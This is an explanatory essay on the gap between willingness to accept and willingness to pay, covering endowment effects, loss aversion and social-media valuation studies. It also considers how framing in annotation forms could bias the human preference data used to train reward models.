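# Willingness to accept, willingness to pay, and the collection of human preference data for reward models

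## Buying prices, selling prices and how reward models learn from choices

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give to obtain something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give something up. Since the 1970s, surveys and experiments have mostly found that WTA is larger than WTP, often by a factor of two or more, although under standard economic theory the two should be close for everyday goods. Economists call the excess the WTA/WTP gap and usually give it as a ratio. The gap makes it hard to measure what a thing is worth to people, because asking what they would pay and asking what they would accept both seem fair but tend to produce different answers. Developers of AI models face a related difficulty. They pay people, called annotators, to judge a model's outputs, and they train later models on those judgments. If the way a developer asks for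 judgments affects them, it will also affect the models trained on them.

### The mug markets

In the classic experiment on the gap, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave a coffee mug to every second student in a Cornell University law and economics class of 44. The campus bookstore sold the same mug for $6. Students without a mug could examine a neighbour's. Everyone then filled in a form listing possible prices. At each price, owners ticked "sell" or "keep", and non-owners ticked "buy" or "not buy". The experimenters used the forms to work out the price at which supply met demand. They ran four such markets in a row and then picked one at random to count for real, so students could learn from earlier rounds, but any round could count. Buyers paid with their own money.

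Since seating alone decided who got a mug, owners as a group should have liked mugs about as much as non-owners did. About half of the 22 mugs should therefore have gone to people who valued them less than some non-owner did, and about 11 should have been sold in each market. The actual numbers sold in the four markets were 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median non-owner offered $2.75 in the first market and $2.25 in the other three.

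Before trading mugs, the same students traded tokens under the same rules. Each student's form stated how much the experimenters would pay that student for a token, between $0.25 and $8.75. The median buying and selling prices were identical, the market price matched the predicted price every time, and students made 12, 11 and 10 trades where theory predicted 11. If confusion about the forms or the bother of trading had kept students from trading mugs, it would have kept them from trading tokens too.

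The token control is weaker evidence against another explanation, that people ask high and offer low out of a habit of haggling. A token's value is printed on the form, so an unreasonable asking price is easier to notice than it would be for a mug, which has no printed value. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler therefore ran a further version with 59 students at Simon Fraser University, in which a random draw set the price and the students were told that their answers could not affect it. The median seller still asked for $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25, and the two groups' answers allowed six trades when 14.5 were expected. The random draw removed any reason to misstate a price, though students could still have done so out of habit.

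Results for other goods were much like those for mugs. Students made 4 or 5 trades in ballpoint pens from the bookstore, compared with a predicted 11. In a face-to-face version, 29 of 35 pairs of students agreed on the sale of a ticket with a fixed cash value, but only seven pairs agreed on the sale of a chocolate bar, where random allocation predicted 17.5 sales. The evidence on whether the gap between selling and buying prices holds steady over repeated markets is less clear than the paper suggests. The gap hardly changed in the Cornell class, but in a repetition with about 74 students who wrote down their own price, the ratio of selling to buying price fell from 3.8 in the first mug market to 1.8 in the fifth.

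### What the mug result is a case of

Richard Thaler named the pattern the endowment effect in 1980. People value a thing more when they own it than when they do not. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, explain this with reference points and loss aversion. A reference point is the state from which a person judges changes as gains or losses. The mug's owner starts with the mug and sees selling it as a loss, while a non-owner starts without one and sees buying it as a gain. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists call this weight λ (lambda). If λ is 2, losing $10 hurts as much as gaining $20 pleases. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955.

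It is safer not to assume that loss aversion causes the endowment effect. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,000 US adults with real money at stake. They found the endowment effect for lotteries but little sign that it was related to people's loss aversion for risk.

Economists had a good reason to expect a ratio near one. A person who owns a mug is richer by one mug than a person who does not, and richer people will generally pay more for a thing. This is an income effect, and for a mug it is tiny. Suppose a student has $1,000, and suppose that money has a logarithmic value to this student, so that each further dollar counts for a little less than the one before. If $3 is the most the student would pay for a mug, then the mug is worth exactly the difference between having $1,000 and having $997. The selling price,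 starting from the same $1,000 with the mug in hand, must make up the same difference:

ln(1,000 + WTA) − ln(1,000) = ln(1,000) − ln(997)

This gives a WTA of 3 × 1,000/997, or about $3.01. A student with only $100 would ask for $3.09. Both are far below $5.25. Robert Willig had shown in 1976 that the difference between WTA and WTP should be negligible whenever income effects are small, and the conventional advice on valuing environmental losses was that the choice of measure hardly mattered in practice. The theory allows a large gap when the stakes are high, as with a person's health or home, because wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can demand.

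### How large the gap is

Much of the evidence comes from goods that have no market price, such as a stretch of marsh, clean air over a valley or a permit to hunt geese. Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what such a good is worth to them. The answers are stated preferences, which people report rather than show through a real choice. For such goods, willingness to accept can be many times willingness to pay. In Thaler's 1980 study, the minimum payment people demanded to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death was ten to a hundred times what they would pay to remove an identical risk they already faced.

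In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tuncel and Hammitt (2014) compiled studies that measured both WTA and WTP for the same good. Across all goods, WTA was on average 3.28 times WTP. The ratio was 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public and non-market goods, and it also depended on study design, such as whether subjects had experience valuing the good. Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 review, the first of its kind, had found an overall average ratio of about 7.

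No newer survey of the whole field seems to have replaced these two. Charles-Cadogan's *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, still relies on them for the size of the gap. Later evidence from health care alone shows a smaller gap. The pooled answers of 2,661 people from six studies give a WTA/WTP ratio of 1.86, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.52 to 2.28. This ratio depends on how the analyst treats people who named a price of zero. The estimate of 1.86 excludes them, and including them with a small positive price makes the ratio much larger.

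An average ratio of 3.28 is therefore a poor guide to any particular case. It combines results for goods as different as mugs and marshes, and from both real and hypothetical sales, so it should not be used as a correction factor in a new setting. The direction of the gap does carry over, since selling prices exceed buying prices across very different goods. So does the warning that the same people can give answers that differ by a factor of two or six depending on whether the question asks them to buy or sell.

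### From choices to scores

Developers of language models usually ask people for choices and rarely for prices. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method of the same name (RLHF), which developers use because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so developers collect comparisons and train a second model to learn the formula from them.

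The process begins with a prompt, such as a request to explain in plain words why the sky is blue. A language model produces two responses, A and B. An annotator reads both and picks the better one, a task called pairwise comparison. Some forms offer a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training. The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of these choices. This model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. Finally, the developer adjusts the original language model so that its responses get higher scores. The reward model replaces the annotators at this stage, so no human needs to judge each response.

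The choices are ordinal data, which means that they tell which response is better. The scores are cardinal, which means that they also tell by how much. The link between the two is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert's chapter on reward models describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, the Bradley–Terry model states:

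P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73, and a single score cannot be interpreted on its own.

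Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. It starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them after each recorded choice, by more when the model had given that choice a lower probability. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. A choice of A then widens the difference in proportion to 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If annotators pick A 73 times in 100, the 73 small increases and 27 larger decreases cancel, and the difference stays at 1. In general, the difference settles at ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of choices that went to A. The model therefore learns the size of a preference from how often annotators disagree. A response that beats its rival 95 times in 100 ends up far ahead, while one that wins 55 times barely leads, even if each of those 55 annotators felt strongly about it.

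In practice, a pair may get only one judgment, but the reward model learns across pairs which features of a text are associated with being picked. Having only one judgment per pair changes little for the argument here.

### The assumption about the question

The formula does not include the question that the annotator answered. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, not the wording of the form, the order of the two responses or the status quo implied by the question. Interpreting r(A) as the quality of response A therefore assumes that asking the question differently would have produced the same scores.

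Economists would say that two questions frame a choice differently if they offer the same options but differ in wording or reference point. In the pair above, 73 of 100 annotators pick A when asked which response is better. Suppose they are instead told that the assistant currently gives response B and asked whether A should replace it. If some annotators hesitate to abandon the current answer and the share for A drops to 60 in 100, the difference in scores becomes ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The measured advantage of A is then less than half what it was, although neither response has changed.

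In symbols, the second form adds a term b to the comparison, so the choice depends on r(A) − r(B) − b, where b is about 0.59 in this example. A frame that raises or lowers the value of both responses by the same amount cancels out in the subtraction, but a frame that favors one response does not. If the newer model's responses always appear as the proposed replacement, the training procedure cannot distinguish b from a real defect in those responses, and the reward model will learn to give them lower scores.

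Specialists know that the assumption is shaky. A lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, traces the single score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. The lecture adds that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context and framing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that reward functions can adequately represent human preferences at all, partly because people construct their preferences as they go. Both arguments draw on theory and general psychology. They establish that framing could distort a reward model, but not whether the distortion is large enough to notice.

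Few measurements exist that would settle that. Lambert calls annotation interface design more art than science, since the effects of small changes are not well studied. Outsiders can seldom check for themselves because, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect them. Collecting preferences again is also expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor is about $500,000.

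### An annotator neither buys nor sells

Findings from experiments with mugs do not automatically apply to reward models, because an annotator who compares two responses does not buy, sell or keep either one. This removes some factors that may widen the gap between buying and selling prices in economic studies. The annotator's budget does not limit the value they place on a response, and there is no price to haggle over. These factors apply only if the annotation form asks for an amount of money.

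Ownership is harder to dismiss, because it can raise a thing's value without any sale. *Owning leads to valuing*, a meta-analysis of 26 samples with 3,024 participants, estimated the effect of mere ownership at 0.57 standard deviations, which is moderate by psychology's conventions. Annotators do not own responses in the ordinary sense, but some write the prompt or rewrite one of the two answers, and in long conversations they often continue from the response they picked a turn earlier. Any of these might give them a stake in one text over the other. This is an inference, and the samples in the meta-analysis all date from before 2019, when hardly anyone did this kind of annotation.

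Such a stake might also influence a choice without changing the annotator's opinion of the text. Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which half of a class of 63 students received a pen. Later, all of them could choose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56 percent chose the pen, compared with 24 percent of the others. Yet when the students rated the attractiveness of various gifts, the pen's owners rated it no higher than the rest did. This conflicts somewhat with the meta-analysis, in which ownership did raise people's valuations, and one class of 63 is weak evidence compared with 26 samples. If the result holds for text, though, annotators' choices could be biased even when a developer finds no bias in their ratings.

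People can have a reference point without money or ownership being involved. If a form presents one response as the current answer, or as the draft to improve on, the annotator judges the other response as a change that could involve a loss. This is the most likely way for the effect seen in the mug markets to enter preference data. Showing two unmarked texts side by side may well avoid most of the effect. In a later mug experiment, students who chose between a mug and cash valued the mug at nearly the same amount as buyers did, which was less than half of what sellers asked.

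## Why the two prices differ and whether one can be converted into the other

Suppose a developer has asked people what payment they would accept to give something up, and now needs to know what they would have paid to get it. Selling prices average about three times buying prices, but dividing every answer by 3 works for each person only if everyone's selling price is the same multiple of their buying price. Whether that is true depends on what causes the gap, which economists disagree about.

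### What loss aversion predicts

The most common explanation in economics is loss aversion, and its simplest version gives an exact ratio. Take a good that is worth G dollars to a person when no loss is involved, and suppose that every dollar counts as much as the next. A seller gains the price and loses the good. The loss counts λ times, so the lowest acceptable price satisfies WTA − λG = 0. A buyer gains the good and loses the price, so the highest acceptable price satisfies G − λ × WTP = 0. Therefore:

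WTA = λG

WTP = G/λ

WTA/WTP = λ²

The loss weight, λ, enters the ratio of selling price to buying price twice, because the seller dislikes losing the good and the buyer dislikes losing the money. At the mean λ of 1.955 from Brown and colleagues, a mug worth $4 would have a selling price of $7.82 and a buying price of $2.05, a ratio of 3.82. Their 95 percent interval for λ runs from 1.820 to 2.102, which gives ratios from 3.31 to 4.42. The average ratio across all goods, 3.28, is just below that range.

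This near match is less impressive than it looks, because the formula depends on what counts as a loss. According to Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016), in *Who's biased?*, the most common version of the argument assumes that buyers do not feel the money they spend as a loss. WTP is then G, and the ratio is λ, or 1.955.

Lottery tickets need a different model, because their owner does not know what they will pay. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed one in which each outcome counts for its ordinary value plus a feeling of gain or loss, relative to every outcome the person might otherwise have had. The letter η (eta) stands for the weight of that feeling. For a ticket that pays a prize or nothing with equal probability, Chapman and colleagues give the ratio as:

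WTA/WTP = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

With η = 1 and λ = 1.955, this is 2.955/2, or 1.48. But the formula appears to contain an error. If the prize is $10, the seller in the model asks $5, the ticket's average payout. A buyer who pays P ends up either 10 − P ahead or P behind, so the highest acceptable price satisfies (1 + η)(10 − P) = (1 + ηλ)P. That price is $4.04, so the ratio is 1.24, which agrees with a more general formula in a footnote of the same paper.

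The same λ can thus imply a ratio anywhere from 1.24 to 3.82, so nobody can calculate a divisor from an estimate of loss aversion without first choosing a model. But under all these models, people who weight losses more heavily should show a larger gap between their two prices, and economists can test this.

### Testing the link person by person

Most experiments on the gap have one group buy and another sell, so they cannot show how any one person's two prices are related. Chapman and colleagues asked the same people for both. The survey company YouGov ran four surveys for them, with 2,000 US adults in 2015, 1,465 of the same people about six months later, and new samples of 1,000 in 2016 and 2020. Every survey included two lottery tickets. A typical ticket offered an even chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing. In the selling question, participants owned the ticket and chose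 whether to keep or sell it at each amount on a list. In the buying question, they had 10,000 points and chose whether to buy the ticket at each price. One question came near the start and the other near the end, in random order. YouGov paid people according to one or two randomly drawn choices.

The researchers chose lottery tickets to make the test as favorable to the theory as possible. Someone might hate losing a mug but not mind losing money, so a test that compared mug prices with money bets could miss a real link. With lottery tickets, both the prices and the bets involve only money.

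On average, people asked for 90 percent of a ticket's expected value (its average payout) to sell it and offered 68 percent to buy it. The selling price was higher for 58 percent of people, and the two prices were equal for 12 percent. The remaining 30 percent offered more than they asked, but the lists were coarse, and coding the answers differently could reduce that share to 15 percent.

The surveys measured loss aversion in three ways. The first estimated λ from ten choices between a bet and a sure amount, and the second measured the largest loss a person would risk for a fixed gain. For both, the relationship with the gap between the two prices was indistinguishable from zero. The third measured the sure amount a person considered as good as an even chance of winning or losing a given sum. On this measure, people who disliked the bet more had smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory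 predicts.

The two prices were also nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08 for each ticket and −0.11 after a correction for measurement error. When people answered the same type of question twice in a survey, their answers correlated at between 0.64 and 0.83, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low correlation between the prices. Selling prices were related to answers to questions that held a lottery fixed and asked which amount of money was equally good, while buying prices were related to answers to questions that held the money fixed and varied the lottery. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people treat the fixed option in a list as something they already have. If so, a form that keeps one response in place while others change might create a reference point without mentioning ownership, though nobody in these surveys judged text.

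*The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2019), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, reported the opposite result, a strong correlation between loss aversion and the endowment effect among 190 Brown University students in a laboratory. The later paper attributes the difference to this selective sample. To check, the researchers surveyed 806 students at the University of Pittsburgh and separately analyzed the people in the national samples with the top 5 percent of scores on a short intelligence test. In each group, one of six comparisons showed the predicted positive link. The two prices were also more closely related, with correlations of 0.16 among the Pittsburgh students and 0.32 among the top scorers.

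This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The positive result for the top scorers comes from 47 people. Only 6 of 150 subgroup comparisons were positive and significant at the 10 percent level, no more than chance would produce. If the explanation is right, however, specialists and crowd workers may differ in how their two prices are related, and a developer should not assume that a finding from one group holds for the other.

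Gächter and colleagues found a positive link between the price gap and loss aversion outside universities. They asked 360 customers of a German car manufacturer for a buying and a selling price for a toy car, and offered them six bets with a fixed gain of €6 and losses from €2 to €7. Customers with a higher ratio of selling to buying price turned down more of the bets, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This may be because a toy car, unlike a lottery ticket, is an object. Chapman and colleagues cite Fehr and Kübler's *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (2022) as evidence against this explanation. Fehr and Kübler gave members of a German household panel either a towel or a notebook at random and let them swap. Only 32 percent did, where about half would have if ownership made no difference, yet swapping had no relationship with loss aversion. But a swap is a yes-or-no measure, much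 coarser than a pair of prices, so the toy-car result still lacks a good explanation.

It is also unclear which price is distorted. If buyers do not feel spending as a loss, their price is the true value and the seller's is inflated. Yechiam and colleagues tested this with lotteries, whose expected value provides a standard. Across 35 articles, selling prices were 0.58 standard deviations higher than buying prices, but they were also closer to the expected value. That could be a coincidence, since risk aversion might lower sellers' prices by about as much as loss aversion raised them. But sellers' prices also ranked the lotteries more accurately, and a uniform shift would not affect a ranking. Converting selling prices into buying prices may therefore make them less accurate. The same test cannot be applied to a language model's responses because they have no expected value to check against.

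### Other explanations and what they imply for annotators

Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations for the gap besides loss aversion, including that participants misunderstand the procedure. The explanations differ on when an annotator's judgment would depend on the starting point. None of the experiments behind them involved annotators, so their implications for annotation are inferred.

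Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that standard theory allows a large gap between the two prices, even without loss aversion, when a good is hard to replace. Someone who sells a mug can buy a similar one, so the cost of a replacement limits what they would demand, but there is no such limit on what people might demand for the loss of a wilderness that can't be replaced.

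Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, devised a test of this argument. Suppose a person would pay at most $2 for a mug and sell it for no less than $6. After selling it for $6, the person is exactly as well off as before, and so would pay up to $6 to get it back. Having $6 more has raised the buying price by $4, or 67 cents per extra dollar. In general, the increase per extra dollar is roughly 1 − WTP/WTA. By this reasoning, someone with a WTA/WTP ratio of 3 who won $100 would spend $67 of it on mugs. Across all the goods in the 45 studies they collected, the implied figure was 86 cents per dollar, far more than anyone has measured when comparing the buying prices of richer and poorer people.

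Substitution cannot explain gaps of that size, but it seems to affect them. In *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993), the gap was smaller when a substitute was available, though it did not close. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two prices converged for candy bars and mugs but stayed apart for a reduction in health risk, even with repeated trading. The result for mugs conflicts with the Cornell markets, where the gap hardly changed. The substitution argument suggests that annotators have little attachment to an ordinary response, because the model can always write another. Substitution would matter more if the question concerned something hard to replace, such as the annotator's privacy.

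The two prices may differ because people are cautious when they don't know what a thing is worth to them. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) gives the example of someone who is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. This person offers $1 when buying, to avoid overpaying, but asks for $2 when selling, to avoid letting it go for too little. The selling price is twice the buying price even though the person weighs losses and gains equally. This ratio depends on the range of values the person considers possible, so it can differ between people and between goods.

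This "cautious utility" model fits much of the evidence. The gap is large for unfamiliar goods, smaller for things people often trade, and absent for tokens with a printed value. It also shrinks when people learn that the market price is somewhere in the middle of the usual range. Loss aversion can explain these patterns only if we also assume that losing something hurts more when it is unfamiliar. Cautious utility also allows the gap to be unrelated to loss aversion, as in the YouGov surveys, but this is weak support because the model permits almost any correlation between the two. Caution doesn't explain why some people offered more to buy a ticket than they asked to sell it. The model has to treat them as incautious, choosing by the best case instead of the worst.

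If annotators are cautious in this way, the starting point should matter most when they find responses hard to judge. An annotator might be told that B is the current answer and think it deserves between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the proposed replacement, A, seems to deserve between 6 and 9. A cautious annotator keeps B, because in the worst case switching loses a point. An annotator who knows the subject well might narrow the scores to 6 for B and 7.5 for A, and would switch. Framing effects should then be largest on technical questions given to people without the relevant training.

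**Salience.** In Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer's salience theory, people give too much weight to whatever stands out. Someone who has just received a free mug compares it with having nothing, so its good points stand out and the selling price rises. Like caution, salience can produce a gap unrelated to loss aversion, but only under particular assumptions about how the two vary between people. An annotator who sees one response alone before the other appears might overvalue it for the same reason. Showing both at once would remove that advantage, but it would also draw attention to the biggest difference between them, whether or not it matters.

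**The order of reasons.** Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007. It holds that people construct a value by asking themselves a series of questions, rather than looking up a stored one. The earlier questions bring more reasons to mind, and those reasons make it harder to think of answers to the later questions. A seller starts with reasons to keep the mug, while a buyer starts with reasons to keep the money. When the experimenters reversed the usual order of the questions, the gap shrank or disappeared. This is good evidence because the experiments changed the supposed cause directly instead of looking for correlations. Chapman and colleagues cite other research which found that buyers of basketball tickets tend to think about the costs of going to the game and sellers about the benefits.

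Query theory is the easiest of these explanations to apply because annotation forms often ask for reasons before a verdict. A form that asks for a response's faults first should produce harsher judgments than one that asks for its strengths first, even if the final question is the same. Asking whether A should replace B may lead annotators to think first of reasons to keep B.

**Getting a good deal.** Some of the gap may come from people's wish to avoid a bad deal rather than from how much they like the thing. A buyer may refuse to pay more than the usual price, and a seller may refuse to take less. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments and a meta-analysis in which ownership did not change what people believed about an item's quality or its proper market price. If the wish for a good deal explained the whole gap,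 a comparison without prices would show no such effect. But it probably doesn't, because there is evidence that mere ownership raises valuations even without a sale.

### What a divisor can correct

Under most of these explanations, the ratio between the two prices varies from person to person. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each state a selling price for the same mug. The example also includes their buying prices, which a developer who had collected only selling prices would not have.

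| | Selling price | Buying price | Selling price divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4 | $3 | $1.33 |
| Ben | $8 | $1 | $2.67 |
| Average | $6 | $2 | $2 |

Dividing by 3 gives the correct average but the wrong price for both people. It also implies that Ben would pay more than Ana, when she would pay three times as much as he would. No other divisor would fix this, because dividing everyone's price by the same number doesn't change their order.

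Pairs like Ana and Ben are not unusual. If selling and buying prices are unrelated, as they nearly were in the YouGov surveys, then in a random pair of people, the one with the higher selling price will have the higher buying price only about half the time. The toy-car data are the most favorable to conversion, but even there the ratio of selling price to buying price was far from constant. Gächter and colleagues fitted the line WTA = 3.66 + 0.57 × WTP to their customers' prices in euros. On that line, a customer who would pay €1 asks for €4.23, more than four times as much, while one who would pay €6 asks for €7.08, or 1.18 times as much. The line accounts for only 31 percent of the variation in selling prices.

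Even converting an average requires the right divisor, which is the average selling price divided by the average buying price. Ana's ratio is 1.33 and Ben's is 8, so the mean of their ratios is 4.67. Dividing their average selling price by that mean gives an average buying price of $1.29 instead of the correct $2. In the YouGov surveys, the correct divisor was 90/68, or 1.32, while the mean of the individual ratios was 2.07 and the median was 1.18. Using the mean would have put the average buying price at 43 percent of expected value, when it was actually 68 percent.

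A divisor can therefore correct an average if it comes from the same good, the same kind of people and the same procedure. To get such a divisor, a developer has to collect some buying prices anyway, for instance by asking a random part of the sample the buying question. The divisor can't recover individual buying prices. Ana's selling price of $4 and Ben's of $8 don't show which of them would pay more, so the developer would have to ask them both for a buying price.

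## Choosing the starting point that a question assumes

No divisor can turn a person's selling price into their buying price, so whoever writes the question has to decide beforehand which to ask for, and therefore whether people will judge something they already have or something they might get. The choice matters a great deal for digital goods such as social media platforms. Because most people use these for free, researchers can ask similar users either what they would pay to continue or what they would accept to stop, and the typical answers can differ by a factor of 20.

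### Prices for keeping Facebook and for leaving it

Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes two surveys with some of the largest gaps on record between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. The first was a pilot in April 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group of Facebook users stated the most they would pay per month to use Facebook. Their median answer was $1 and their mean was $7.38, and 46 percent said they would pay nothing. Another group stated the least they would accept per month to stop using it. Their median was $59 and their mean was $74.99.

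The reported group sizes, 215 and 234, add up to 449, but the stated total is 439. Sunstein's column on the pilot, Bloomberg's *Facebook Users Want to Be Paid a Lot to Quit* (2018), reports the same medians and means, but it gives both group sizes as a round 200, so it can't show which number is wrong. One mistyped digit would explain the mismatch, and a difference of ten people could not close the gap between $1 and $59.

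Sunstein then asked a nationally representative sample of Americans the same two questions. For Facebook, the median answers were $5 to keep it and $98.50 to give it up. The survey also covered eight other platforms. The figures below are for people who use each platform, and the ratios are calculated from Sunstein's medians and means.

| Platform | Median to keep, per month | Median to give up, per month | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means |
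|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $5 | $99 | 19.8 | 5.4 |
| Instagram | $5 | $100 | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| LinkedIn | $8 | $99 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Pinterest | $5 | $100 | 20.0 | 4.9 |
| Reddit | $10 | $99 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Snapchat | $5 | $100 | 20.0 | 4.3 |
| WhatsApp | $10 | $100 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| X (Twitter) | $5 | $100 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| YouTube | $5 | $88 | 17.6 | 5.3 |

Sunstein calls this a "super endowment effect" and knows of no other area with so large a disparity, although the answers about risk of death in Thaler's 1980 study differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. The gap looks less unusual when means are compared instead of medians. The ratios of means run from 2.9 to 5.4, not far from the 3.28 that Tuncel and Hammitt found across all goods. A minority of users would pay a lot, which raises the mean buying price but leaves the median at a few dollars.

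Neither set of answers looks much like a measurement of value. People use these nine platforms for very different purposes, yet the median selling price for every one is between $88 and $100. Many respondents may have chosen a round number to mean "a lot". The median Facebook user would pay $5, and so would the median person who does not use Facebook.

### Why the answers are so far apart

Loss aversion alone cannot produce ratios this large. Unlike someone buying a mug, a Facebook user who is asked what they would pay to keep access already has the good. Refusing to pay means losing Facebook, which counts as λG, and paying means losing money, which counts as λ × WTP. The two loss weights cancel, so WTP = G. The selling price is still λG, so the ratio is λ, or about 2. Even the ratio of means for Facebook is well above that.

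Sunstein suggests that many of the low buying prices are protest answers. People who have always had Facebook for free resent the idea of a fee, and they say $0 to reject it rather than to report what Facebook is worth to them. *Valuing Facebook* (2019), Sunstein's original paper on the surveys, adds that the high selling prices may also be protests, from users who dislike the idea of being paid to leave.

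Some users may also mean what they say. Sunstein calls social media a possible "Wasting Time Good", which people use out of habit but on reflection consider worthless. Someone can use such a platform for an hour a day and still see no reason to pay for it. This possibility explains a low buying price better than a high selling price, since a person who thinks a platform wastes their time should want little compensation for leaving it.

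The two questions may also bring different alternatives to mind. People think of what else they could buy with the money when asked what they would pay, but may give less thought to how they would use it when asked what they would accept. This resembles query theory, in which the first reasons that come to mind crowd out later ones.

Similar gaps for privacy help separate these readings. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 to allow access to it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, also found markedly different values in a field experiment, depending on whether people considered accepting money to disclose private information or paying to protect public information. Privacy doesn't take up hours of the day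 that people regret spending, so wasted time cannot explain the survey's ratio of 16. Protest could explain it, because people may object to paying for something they believe is already theirs. So could neglected alternatives, and the surveys were not designed to tell these two explanations apart.

### Prices after a month away

If people misjudge what they would lose by leaving a platform, spending time away might correct the price they ask. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2020. According to Sunstein, they recruited 2,743 users through advertisements on Facebook and asked how much money each would accept to deactivate Facebook for a month. The median answer was $100. Of the 61 percent who asked for less than $102, a randomly chosen half were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, while the other half carried on as before.

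On average, the people who left were happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed. The improvement was small, about 25 to 40 percent of what therapy usually achieves. Yet when the researchers asked the people who had left how much they would want to be paid for another month away, the median answer was still about $86.

Some may have remembered their first figure and adjusted it only slightly. But the price may also reflect things that measures of mood leave out. The people who left knew less about politics afterwards, and they may have missed contact with friends and family. A person can reasonably accept a little more anxiety to keep that knowledge and contact. So although the $86 shows that a selling price can stay high when the loss turns out to be milder than expected, it does not prove that people misjudge their own interests. Allcott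 and colleagues did not ask for buying prices, so the experiment cannot show whether those would have been closer to people's experience.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A question about giving something up also assumes something about whether other people will give it up too. Someone who leaves TikTok while their friends stay gives up more than someone whose friends leave too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. To give students a reason to answer truthfully, the experimenters drew payments at random and offered them only to students whose answers implied they would accept.

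They first asked active users what payment they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked the same question on the assumption that all other participating students at the university would receive an offer to deactivate, and the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, they asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at once, including the student's own. The average user was now willing to pay for this, $24 in the case of TikTok and $6 for Instagram. (Sunstein's chapter gives $59 and $28 for leaving TikTok alone and together, from an earlier draft.)

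Bursztyn and colleagues explain the change of sign with a simple identity. Let u be a person's wellbeing, in dollars, when others use the platform and this person does not, compared with a world without the platform. Then:

value of personal access = value of the platform's existence − u

For TikTok, 55 = −24 − u, so u is −79. The average user would be $24 better off over four weeks if TikTok disappeared from campus. Compared with that outcome, they would be $79 worse off if they alone had to do without it. Each student is therefore better off staying on TikTok than leaving alone, even though many would prefer that it disappeared from campus, which no student can bring about alone. The same calculation gives u = −53 for Instagram.

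An endowment effect cannot explain this reversal, because it can make a loss look larger than it is but cannot make a person pay to lose something they want to keep. General hostility to technology companies is also an unlikely cause, because the students still put a large positive value on map apps when asked about everyone losing them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a later brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that the average payment to remove TikTok from campus rises to $43 when non-users are included.

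The averages may not apply to all users, because only 57 percent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students thought there was only about a 45 percent chance that the campus-wide Instagram deactivation would happen. Their doubt probably made the result look too weak, since students who thought the deactivation was more likely placed an even lower value on Instagram's existence.

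### What people would accept to give up AI chatbots

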